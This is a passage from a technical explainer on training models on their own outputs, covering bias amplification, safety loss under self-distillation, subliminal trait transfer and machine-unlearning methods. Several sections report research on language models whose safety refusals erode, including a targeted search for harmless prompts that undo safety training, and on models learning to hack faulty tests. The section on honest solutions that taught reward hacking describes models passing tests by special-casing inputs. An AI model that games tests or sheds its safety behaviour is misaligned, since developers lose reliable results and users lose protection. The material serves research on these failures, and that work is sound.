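which gives b = δk/m. The model's own extra bias is therefore δ(m + k)/m. Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is an upper limit in every round, provided that δ does not grow with the dataset. If the model labels 80 per cent of the new examples, the limit is 5δ, and if it labels half of them, the limit is 2δ. With no new human labels there is no limit.

The bias grew very little in their first experiment. They trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures showed dogs and ran the loop for 90 rounds. The share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80 per cent of the new data, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew. The classifier always picked the most probable class, but it behaved much as if it were sampling its labels, because classifiers that fit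 their training data exactly tend to reproduce its label proportions where they are uncertain.

Gender bias was much larger. For activities such as cooking, where about 70 per cent of the training labels were female, the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97 per cent when most of the labels were model-made and 95 per cent when half were. In the 97 per cent case, most of the exaggeration (20 of the 27 points) came from ordinary training on human labels, and training on model-made labels added the other 7. Predictions for activities with mostly male labels became more male.

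The third experiment found no increase in toxicity. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completed sentences taken from the web, and 80 per cent of each round's new data came from the model. With top-p sampling, 14.5 per cent of completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. With beam search, the share fell to 11.5 per cent, but the text became more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, which the researchers used as a rough measure of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 under sampling.

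Training for five times as many epochs kept the number of quotation marks under beam search down to 0.8, because a model that memorises its data reproduces the data's proportions. But it also raised perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599, so few developers would want to use it.

### Political bias over generations

Political bias did grow in a later experiment with GPT-2, which leaned further to the right with each generation of training (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2025, *Bias Amplification*). Holistic AI, where some of the researchers work, describes the test material as US political news. The researchers tried three remedies, called overfitting, preservation and accumulation. The bias kept growing even when these controlled model collapse, and different sets of neurons seemed to be responsible for the bias and the collapse.

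Keeping old data limits how much error grows in many of the settings that Gerstgrasser et al. and others have studied, but it did not stop the slant in this experiment. A model's output can stay varied and fluent while the average opinion it expresses shifts. The experiment used only one small, old model and one kind of news, so it gives little reason to expect current models to drift rightward or by a similar amount.

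Such drift may come from a preference that every generation shares. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) compares repeated self-improvement to the evolution of human culture, in which each learner learns from the previous one. A slight preference that each learner adds can build up even if it was hardly visible in the original data.

Users can also change the training data. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) considers a deployed model that serves one group badly. People in that group use it less, so the next model is trained on fewer of their queries. In terms of the benefit ratio, the group would then have worse labels and fewer examples.

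### A harmless cue that undid safety training

In these studies, some form of the bias was usually present at the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (October 2026) report a more surprising case, in which a model became unsafe after training on its own safe answers. They call this progressive misalignment.

The experiment used two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The training set was 20 harmful requests, all of which both models initially refused or answered safely. In the off-policy version, the model read a request together with a fixed cue, the word "Excellent", and wrote an answer. One gradient step then trained it to give the same token probabilities without seeing the cue. The updated model wrote the next answer, so the target changed after every step.

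The researchers tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that did not include the training requests. The share of questions that the model answered instead of refusing rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B. Training took six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 updates, for Qwen3 and four passes for Phi-4. Scores on a school arithmetic test and an instruction-following test did not fall, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have missed the change.

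Another cue, "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests, raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89 per cent. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same. On-policy training had a weaker effect. Compliance reached 47 to 57 per cent with "Excellent", and 73 per cent for Qwen3 with the owl cue.

Fixed cues are artificial, so the researchers also had a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, play two versions of a friendly user: an enthusiastic learner and someone who valued practical usefulness. Both were told to accept refusals and never ask for an exception. In the on-policy version, the user commented on each answer and at first praised the refusals. Compliance still rose from 31 to as much as 55 per cent on-policy and 64 per cent off-policy. However, the on-policy user's instructions also required it to be positive about every answer, so it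 would praise an unsafe answer as readily as a refusal.

Most sets of five harmful prompts and 15 randomly chosen harmless ones still made the models less safe, as the table of SORRY-Bench compliance shows.

| Training with the cue "Excellent" | Qwen3 14B (%) | Phi-4 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 26 |
| 20 harmful requests, off-policy | 97 | 94 |
| 5 harmful and 15 harmless, off-policy | 72 | 90 |
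| 5 harmful and 15 harmless, on-policy | 14 | 75 |
| Selected harmless prompts only, off-policy | 83 | 70 |
| Selected harmless prompts only, on-policy | 53 | 70 |

Training on random harmless prompts alone did not cause misalignment. To find harmless prompts that did, the researchers collected an unsafe answer to each of a set of harmful questions from an already misaligned model, and a safe answer from the original model. They then calculated how a training step on each harmless prompt would change the model's preference between the safe and unsafe answers. They trained on the prompts that most favoured the unsafe answers and repeated the selection as the model changed. Checking that every prompt is harmless therefore does not guarantee safety. However, this was a deliberate search that needed a misaligned model, and an ordinary collection of harmless prompts would be unlikely to contain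 only prompts like those selected.

Some answers that counted as compliant were probably not very harmful. Off-policy training on selected harmless prompts raised Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench to 83 per cent, but it raised the average score on StrongREJECT, a test that measures how harmful an answer is, to only 24 per cent. With on-policy training, the StrongREJECT score did not rise significantly.

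The main figures also come from the worst point of each run. The researchers discarded models that gave nonsensical answers more than 5 per cent of the time, then reported the epoch with the highest combined misalignment score on a validation set. If training continued long enough, the models lost coherence and, for instance, began to echo the cue.

Compliance increased more in larger models. With off-policy training and the cue "Excellent", the change rose steadily across six Qwen3 models, from slightly below zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 64 percentage points at 32 billion. Small models complied more to begin with, so they had less room to get worse, but the researchers think larger models also respond more strongly to a cue in their context, which gives the student more to learn. They tested only two model families and no model above 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the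 trend continues in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### How small shifts might compound

Compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher or fine-tuned the models on the teacher's first 20 safe answers, so the rise depended on a moving target. It also depended on the cue, because without the cue the target would be an exact copy of the model's own predictions.

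The cue may slightly change the probabilities of the first few tokens, and repeated training may compound the change. During training, the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer. This agrees with earlier research that found safety training to be shallow, meaning that it mainly affects whether an answer opens with a refusal. Once an answer has begun with something like "Certainly", little in the model's training stops it from continuing.

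For example, suppose a model begins a compliant answer with a probability of 2 per cent, and the cue multiplies the odds by 1.1. With a frozen teacher, the student would end at 2.2 per cent. If the student fully matches the cued teacher at each update and then becomes the next teacher, the odds grow by a factor of 1.1 every time. The probability reaches 12 per cent after 20 updates, 48 per cent after 40 and 86 per cent after 60.

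This example assumes that the cue encourages compliance from the start, but adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts left compliance about the same or lowered it. Compounding that effect alone would have made the models safer. Either the cue's effect changed direction as the model changed, or the first tokens shifted in a way that compliance rates did not yet show. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the researchers can't yet predict which cues are dangerous.

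### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model with an unwanted trait can pass it to a student model through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the resulting numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

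The trait a teacher passes on can also be harmful. According to Nature Asia, students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher produced harmful output even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model (for instance, two copies of GPT-4.1), which is always the case in self-distillation.

The core of the proof by Cloud and colleagues explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the starting model's by a small change d. For any input, let J be the matrix that shows how each parameter affects each logit. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about Jd, and its probabilities by

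q − p ≈ HJd

where H is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which converts small changes in logits into changes in probabilities. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did and takes one gradient step with learning rate α to match q, it moves by

s = αJᵀ(q − p) ≈ αJᵀHJd

The overlap between the two movements is

d · s ≈ α(Jd)ᵀH(Jd)

For any vector v, vᵀHv is the variance of v's entries when answers have probabilities p, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the loss concerns cats and every input is a list of numbers.

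A simplified model with two parameters and one numerical output shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a higher first parameter makes the model fonder of cats, and the teacher's first parameter has risen by 0.1. If the output on a number prompt is the first parameter plus twice the second, the teacher's output also rises by 0.1. A student with the same structure copies the rise by increasing both parameters, so it becomes fonder of cats too. A student whose output is twice the second parameter minus the first would lower its first parameter to copy the rise, and so become less fond of cats.

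The proof assumes that the teacher and student each take one small training step and that the student matches the teacher's full probabilities, whereas the experiments use many steps and sampled, filtered text. A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt has unchanged parameters, so the proof applies to it only if the prompt acts like a small change to those parameters. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and note that they mostly studied simple traits such as favourite animals.

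Researchers dispute how general the effect is. They have found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper studies open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the paper is right, LoRA can't explain progressive misalignment, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all the parameters. Their loop also didn't start with a misaligned teacher that could have passed on a trait.

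### Good answers that taught a bad habit

Developers often filter a model's output before training on it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues showed that a model can still learn bad behaviour from this training even when the filter removes every bad answer.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and the wrong test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating the input as a special case, which the researchers call a hack. A prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even by hacking, and it did so 28 per cent of the time. They then kept only the honest solutions, checking them with a language model and by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 that remained.

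Hacking became less common when the encouraging prompt stayed in the training data. Removing the prompt raised hacking above the original rate on new problems of the same kind, even though every training example ended in an honest solution. The reasoning before the solutions may explain the increase. In half the examples it mentioned the test cases, in 32 per cent it included an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it pointed out that a test was wrong. A student trained on this reasoning without the prompt learned to think about the tests even when it wasn't told to.

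The target here combines two operations from the first section. It conditions the model on extra context, then deletes some answers and renormalizes. Suppose that without the prompt, 10 per cent of responses reason about the tests and hack them, 10 per cent reason about the tests but solve the task honestly, and 80 per cent are honest solutions with ordinary reasoning. With the prompt, the shares are 28, 36 and 36 per cent. Deleting the hacks leaves equal shares of the two honest kinds, so the target raises the share of responses that reason about the tests from 20 to 50 per cent. At first, half the responses that reason about the tests end in a hack. If training reduces that to 30 per cent while raising the share of such responses to 50 per cent, the model hacks 15 per cent of the time instead of 10.

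Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain all of this. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, removing the prompt always led to more hacking than leaving it in, which suggests that the meaning of the text caused part of the effect. GPT-4o hacked more often after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, did so less after training, perhaps because they already reasoned about the tests and only the honest endings were new to them.

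Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions without the prompt encouraging hacking caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. A reader objected that the models trained on hacks had seen that prompt during training, so they may have learned to hack only when told to. The study covers one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. It did not test training on the solutions without their reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning caused the hacking.

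### Self-distillation that improved safety

The same kind of target can make a model safer if the added context encourages safe behaviour. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) wanted to restore the safety of models that had become more willing to answer harmful requests after training in reasoning. They gave a frozen copy of the model each harmful request with an instruction saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse. The copy answered harmless requests without this instruction. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3, removed any unsafe answers, and the model trained on the rest without seeing the instruction.

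In the table, the unsafe score is the average of four rates, three for harmful answers and one for needless refusals, so lower is better. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

| Model | Unsafe score before | Unsafe score after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
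| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Qwen3-8B refused 1.2 per cent of harmless requests after this training, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. After training on fixed refusals without real reasoning, it refused 37.6 per cent.

Filtering alone did not make Qwen3-8B safer. When Lee and colleagues left out the refusal instruction and kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe, the model's unsafe score after training was 21.3, slightly worse than before. A request that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3 per cent chance of passing this filter, compared with 77 per cent for one it answers safely 95 per cent of the time. The training set therefore consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well.

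Lee and colleagues also explain why using the model's own answers might preserve its other abilities. Let α be the probability that the original model p gives an acceptable answer, and let p⁺ be the renormalized self-target, with unacceptable answers deleted. For any target r that contains only acceptable answers,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the same for every r, and the second is zero only when r equals p⁺. Deleting the unacceptable answers and renormalizing is therefore the smallest change, by this measure, that removes them. The refusal instruction moves the target away from p⁺ on harmful requests, but answers from another model may move it further. Training Qwen3-1.7B on refusals from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its reasoning accuracy by 22.6 points. But training on another model's answers did not always do worse. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a method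 that used a larger teacher reached an unsafe score of 13.6, though it lowered reasoning accuracy to 64.5 per cent.

The safety figures may somewhat overstate how safe the model is, because Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and judged whether the final answers were harmful. If the classifier misses some kind of unsafe answer, the model could learn to give such answers and still score well. The method also requires a model that can already recognise harmful requests. Lee and colleagues tested it only on single questions, not longer conversations.

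These gains don't contradict progressive misalignment, since Lee and colleagues used a frozen teacher and a cue that asked for refusals. They also tried on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, again with a frozen teacher, and it lowered the unsafe score from 48.2 to 28.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise saw no rise in compliance when the teacher was frozen, or when it moved but the cue asked the model not to help. Compliance rose when the teacher moved and the cue had no clear bearing on safety. Much of the feedback developers use to teach a model to code or solve maths problems could fit that description. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated self-distillation on such feedback also reduces refusals.

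## The view that an edited self-target can remove knowledge

Lee and colleagues deleted unsafe answers from a model's output to change how it behaves. Unlearning methods use the same kind of edit to make a model lose information. European data protection law lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and a developer may also want a model to forget copyrighted text or insecure code. The surest method is to train a new model without the data to be forgotten (the forget set), but this costs too much for a large language model. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model. Researchers judge them by forgetting (how little of the forget set the model still reproduces) and by utility (how well it does everything else).

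### Why gradient ascent wrecks the model

The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. If y is the answer to forget, ordinary training lowers −log p_y, and gradient ascent raises it. That is the same as minimising log p_y, whose gradient on the logits is

1 − p_y for the forgotten answer and −p_k for every other answer k

For answer A in the four-answer question, this gives (0.4, −0.3, −0.08, −0.02). Once A's probability has fallen to 0.01, the push on its logit is 0.99, so the method pushes hardest after the model has almost stopped giving the answer. Because log p_y has no minimum, training has no end point, and the extra pushes damage other predictions through the shared parameters.

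*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* tested gradient ascent and three related methods on a model that had memorised copyrighted code. The methods reached forgetting scores of about 90 per cent, but the model lost more than 60 per cent of its ability to write working programs. Some of the resulting models refused to write code or produced only line breaks.

One of the three, negative preference optimization (NPO), tries to slow gradient ascent down. It multiplies the gradient by

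2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where p is the current probability of the whole unwanted response and p₀ is its starting probability. With the common setting β = 0.1, a thousandfold fall in p reduces this factor only from 1 to 0.67. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, found that NPO hardly changed the model's predictions on the forget set at first, then unlearned briefly and collapsed, so a developer would have to stop it at exactly the right moment.

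The ideal target for a better method would be the retrained reference's predictions, which are usually ordinary guesses. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when a fictional author was born. The correct answer is June 9, 1951, and a model that never saw that answer gives August 12, 1971.

Without a retrained model for reference, the target has to use the original model's own predictions for the remaining answers. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unilogit* that this is reasonable when the forget set is small and resembles the rest of the data, because the original and retrained models' predictions should then mostly agree. Seo and colleagues found some support for this in image classifiers. A classifier trained without one class represented images of that class much like images of the classes they most resembled. The assumption is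 weaker where the forgotten data also affected how the model ranks the remaining answers.

### The gradient of a renormalized self-target

Deleting answer y and renormalizing gives a target of 0 for y and p_k/(1 − p_y) for every other answer k. The gradient is prediction minus target, so it equals

p_y for the deleted answer

and, for every other answer k,

p_k − p_k/(1 − p_y) = −p_k·p_y/(1 − p_y)

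For A in the four-answer question, this gives the earlier (0.6, −0.45, −0.12, −0.03).

The same gradient comes from the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_y), which researchers first used to stop language models from repeating themselves. By the chain rule, its gradient is ∇p_y / (1 − p_y). The softmax gives ∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y(1 − p_y) and ∂p_y/∂z_k = −p_y·p_k, and dividing both by 1 − p_y gives the two expressions above. Training on a renormalized target that is recomputed at every step is therefore exactly unlikelihood training. If the target is frozen, the two match only at the first step.

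On a single question, the renormalized gradient also points in the same direction as the gradient from gradient ascent and differs only in size. Here it is 1.5 times (0.4, −0.3, −0.08, −0.02).

| Probability of the unwanted answer | Push on its logit, gradient ascent | Push on its logit, renormalized target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

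Gradient ascent hardly lowers the probability of an answer the model is nearly certain of, which may explain the slow start that Dong and colleagues saw with NPO. Deleting the answer from the target has the strongest effect when the model is nearly certain of it, and the effect weakens as the answer disappears from the output.

An experiment in the code study suggests that this fading matters. The study's method can set the deleted token's target below zero, so training keeps pushing the token down even after its probability reaches zero. A target of exactly zero worked best. Models trained with negative targets collapsed, and lower targets made them collapse sooner.

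The gradient also determines which answers replace the deleted one. B's logit rises by 0.45 for every 0.03 that D's rises, so B, the runner-up, gains most. That is harmless if B is an unrelated guess, but B may be another way of stating the same fact, and the gradient does not distinguish between the two cases. Suppose training deletes "June" after "was born on". The next most likely token may be "9", and the model can then continue with "June 1951".

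### Using a second model to find what to lower

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published "Who's Harry Potter?", which presented an early method for making a language model forget a series of books. As Vasilev and colleagues describe it, the method first trains a copy of the model further on the books. Comparing this reinforced copy with the original shows which tokens are most closely tied to the books. The method then mixes the two models' outputs to produce fine-tuning labels that replace book-specific tokens with generic ones.

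Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, turned this comparison into a target for the model's full output distribution. Their target logit for each token is

original logit − α × max(0, reinforced logit − original logit)

where α sets the strength of forgetting. Only tokens that become more likely with further training lose anything. Suppose that in the four-answer question B is a paraphrase of A, and that further training raises A's logit by 2 and B's by 1 while lowering the other two. With α = 2, the target is about (0.07, 0.27, 0.53, 0.13). Unlike simple deletion, this target lowers the paraphrase too.

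Wang and colleagues tested RKLD on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. A model learns all the questions and then has to forget some. The test for forgetting compares the model's preference for right over wrong answers with that of the retrained reference, and a method passes if the p-value is above 0.05. When the model had to forget 10 per cent of the questions, RKLD was the only method that passed without training on the rest. A high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference between the models.

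As an unlearned model, the edited target did badly on paraphrased questions and lost a lot of utility, but the student trained to match it did well on both. Wang and colleagues think the reinforced copy generalises badly because the original model had already learned everything in the forget set. They do not fully explain why the student does better than its target.

### Deleting a class from an image classifier

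Image classification is the simplest setting for deletion because each class has a single output. Seo and colleagues alternated training on the renormalized target with ordinary training, and needed only one image to keep for each image to forget. They also added a loss term that moved the forgotten images' internal features towards those of the remaining classes.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 92.9 per cent to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.3 per cent, compared with 92.2 for the retrained reference. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy on the remaining classes was 58.1 per cent, compared with 59.1 for the retrained reference.

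The method also removed a backdoor that made the classifier give an attacker's chosen label to images with a black patch. The patch worked 99.5 per cent of the time before unlearning and 8.3 per cent afterwards, close to the 7.4 per cent for the retrained reference. The images to forget came from many classes, so the method can remove an association as well as a class.

But zero accuracy on a forgotten class is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Seo and colleagues point out that anyone can achieve it by setting that class's bias in the final layer to minus infinity, which leaves all earlier layers unchanged.

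### Lowering one logit

UNDIAL, Dong and colleagues' method, applies a softer edit to language models. At each position in the text to forget, it subtracts a fixed number γ from the logit of the actual next token. It computes the resulting targets once, from the starting model, and trains on them with cross-entropy.

Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides the token's odds by e^γ. With γ = 3, a token with a probability of 0.6 gets a target of 0.07, but one with a probability of 0.999 still gets 0.98. This setting would therefore barely affect a firmly memorised passage. With γ = 10, the target for the 0.999 token is 0.04.

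The researchers tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, a small open model from 2021, using passages it was known to have memorised. In the table, the extraction score measures how many three-token sequences the model's continuations share with the memorised text. MAUVE is higher when generated text resembles human writing more closely. Strength is each method's own setting, so its values can't be compared between methods.

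| Method | Strength | Extraction score | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL | 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 |
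| UNDIAL | 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 | 0.005 |

NPO and UNDIAL did about equally well when they cut extraction by roughly half. With stronger forgetting, NPO's text became incoherent while UNDIAL's stayed usable, though UNDIAL's perplexity had almost quadrupled. The low perplexity under gradient ascent is misleading because endlessly repeated text is easy to predict. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changed little, as the algebra suggests, because a target already close to zero can barely fall further.

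Dong and colleagues also tried lowering the target probability of only nouns or named entities, which gave a better balance between forgetting and fluency. Words such as "the" and "of" carry little private information, so training the model to predict them less mainly harms its grammar.

### Unilogit and the order of the KL divergence

Vasilev and colleagues, most of them at eBay, wanted to avoid choosing γ. Unilogit sets the unwanted token's target probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and keeps the other tokens in proportion. Setting the softmax equal to 1/|V| and solving for the target logit gives

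log( Σ exp(zᵢ) / (|V| − 1) )

where the sum covers every token except the unwanted one. For Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, the target probability is about 0.00003, whether the token starts at 0.6 or 0.999. Unilogit recomputes its targets from the current model throughout training.

The next table compares methods on two benchmarks. MUSE-News tests whether a model can forget some BBC articles and still answer questions about others. RWKU tests whether a model can forget famous people without forgetting related people and facts, and it provides no examples of what to keep. Lower scores are better in the "forget" columns, and higher scores are better in the "keep" columns. For methods with several runs, the table shows the run that forgot the most among those with a "keep" score above 48 on MUSE-News or 60 on RWKU.

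| Method | MUSE-News, forget | MUSE-News, keep | RWKU, forget | RWKU, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3 | 55.0 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| Retrained reference | 33.9 | 52.3 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.5 | 51.8 | 39.3 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 57.6 | 51.2 | 19.3 | 60.0 |
| RKLD | 55.0 | 50.4 | 28.1 | 33.4 |
| UNDIAL | 56.0 | 48.6 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
| Unilogit | 52.4 | 50.9 | 20.4 | 65.7 |

Unilogit had the best results on MUSE-News, but it covered only 37 per cent of the distance from the original model to the retrained reference. An automated test could still detect that the forgotten articles had been in the training data. The gains were larger on RWKU, though NPO removed roughly as much of the target knowledge and lost only a little more of the related knowledge. RKLD and UNDIAL did much worse here than in their developers' own tests, and RKLD lost more than half the knowledge it was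 supposed to keep. Vasilev and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves, so less careful tuning could explain some of the difference.

The Unilogit paper describes the method as robust to changes in its settings, but some of its results raise doubts about this. In one test, the model had to forget 387 product listings from one eBay seller. One run cut the overlap with the forgotten listings from 89.3 to 0.2 and kept the score on similar listings at 78.2, close to the original 80.8. Another run removed the overlap entirely, but the score on similar listings fell to 25.8.

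Unilogit and RKLD both put the student first in the KL divergence, an order known as reverse KL. Their developers argue that this order suits unlearning because it penalises a student for giving high probability to something the target makes unlikely. The gradient supports only part of this argument. For Unilogit's moving target, the push on the unwanted logit is

p_y(1 − p_y) × (current logit − target logit)

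With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the reverse KL gradient on the answer's logit has a size of 2.6 when the answer's probability is 0.6, compared with 0.6 for forward KL. At a probability of 0.01, the sizes are 0.06 and 0.01. At 0.999, however, reverse KL gives 0.02 and forward KL gives almost 1. Reverse KL therefore pushes harder at lower probabilities, but it is slow to shift an answer whose probability is close to 1.

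Experiments also differ on which order of the KL arguments is better. Vasilev and colleagues found that reverse KL made the model forget considerably more on MUSE-News at the same utility, and Wang and colleagues also preferred it. The code study got its best results from cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as target-first KL when the target is frozen.

### Choosing which tokens to edit

Hu and colleagues noticed that a model usually gives lower probabilities to the informative tokens in a passage, such as names and dates, than to punctuation and common phrases. This tends to hold even for memorised passages, where all the probabilities are high. SHRED uses this pattern to decide where to edit:

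1. The starting model reads the passage and gives the probability of each token that comes next.
2. The method marks the half of the positions with the lowest probabilities. It skips the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because they have little context.
3. At the marked positions, it deletes the actual token and renormalizes. At the others, the target is an unedited copy of the starting model's prediction.
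4. The student trains on all these frozen targets together, using only the most likely tokens at each position.

When the deletions begin to disturb the student's general language ability, the frozen copies counteract the disturbance. To do this, other methods need a separate set of examples of what the model should retain.

SHRED can also delete the smallest set of answers whose combined probability is at least 0.9. In the four-answer question, this removes both A and B and leaves a target of (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2). This prevents B from taking A's place if B is a paraphrase of A, but the model needlessly loses B if it is just a sensible guess.

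The table compares SHRED with the original model and the retrained reference. It also includes Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch to study memorisation. The "forget" columns measure how much of the unwanted material remains. The "keep" columns measure related knowledge for MUSE and general ability for the others.

| Benchmark | Forget: original | Forget: SHRED | Forget: retrained | Keep: original | Keep: SHRED | Keep: retrained |
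|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | 0.584 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.552 | 0.389 | 0.550 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.594 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.669 | 0.519 | 0.745 |
| Hubble, facts about people | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
| RWKU | 80.1 | 27.7 | – | 63.5 | 56.5 | – |

SHRED's forgetting was very close to the retrained reference's. On MUSE, however, the model lost over a fifth of what it knew about the books and articles it was meant to keep. On TOFU, the overall utility score rose slightly, even though the model's knowledge of the fictional authors it should have kept fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The score is an average that also includes knowledge of real authors, which rose from 0.07 to 0.25, apparently because unlearning undid some of the damage from training the model on fictional ones.

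In the birth-date example, the model answered March 25, 1951 after SHRED. Hu and colleagues count this as forgotten, but the year is still correct. One answer is weak evidence, and the model could have guessed the year, but the example illustrates how part of a fact might survive.

In tests by Hu and colleagues, editing every position, as UNDIAL does, gave a worse balance between forgetting and utility than editing half of them. Editing between 50 and 75 per cent of positions worked best. Small batches also preserved utility better than large ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many passages strengthens the part of the update they share, which is mostly ordinary language. Wilson and colleagues relied on the same averaging to help models learn mathematics, but in unlearning, strengthening the shared part reduces utility.

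SHRED can't remove knowledge that is missing from the forget set, the documents supplied for unlearning. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, it lowered accuracy by only about three to five percentage points. Hu and colleagues checked five questions whose answers shared a keyword with documents in the forget set, and only one of the matching documents contained relevant knowledge. Another match was the word "address", which referred to computer memory in the question and network hardware in the document. From this small check, they estimate that the forget set contains the knowledge needed to answer only 10 to 15 per cent of the questions. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject would therefore need a forget set that covers it.

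### Causing collapse on purpose

All these methods need the text the model should forget, so the developer has to keep the private data and process it again. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) propose Partial Model Collapse, a method that needs only the questions. It repeatedly trains the model on its own answers, so that the model's distribution collapses only on those questions.

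For each question, the current model writes n answers. A reward function r scores them, for example by how much they differ from the original model's answer. The method then picks answer xᵢ with probability

exp(r(xᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ)/τ)

where a lower temperature τ favours the best-scoring answer more strongly. The model trains on the chosen answer by cross-entropy, alongside ordinary training on questions it should still answer.

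This can come close to deleting an answer. Suppose the original answer A scores 0, the other three answers score 1, and τ is so low that the method always picks one of the others if any is sampled. With five samples, it picks A only if all five are A, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The average target is therefore about (0.08, 0.69, 0.18, 0.05), close to the (0, 0.75, 0.2, 0.05) that would result from removing A and renormalizing. If the model learns this target fully, A almost disappears in the next round.

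The method is much slower with firmly memorised answers. If A has a probability of 0.999, five samples include another answer only 0.5 per cent of the time. Direct deletion makes its largest updates in this case.

Scholten and colleagues prove that the expected reward rises to its maximum if the starting model sometimes gives a response with the highest reward. Because the proof assumes perfect fitting and no sampling error, the collapse it describes comes from selecting answers, whereas the collapse Shumailov and colleagues studied came mainly from finite samples. The theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible final answer, because gibberish may differ from the original answer more than a plausible guess does.

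The researchers tested their method on TOFU, using models from three families with up to 12 billion parameters. It gave better combinations of forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to answer "I don't know".

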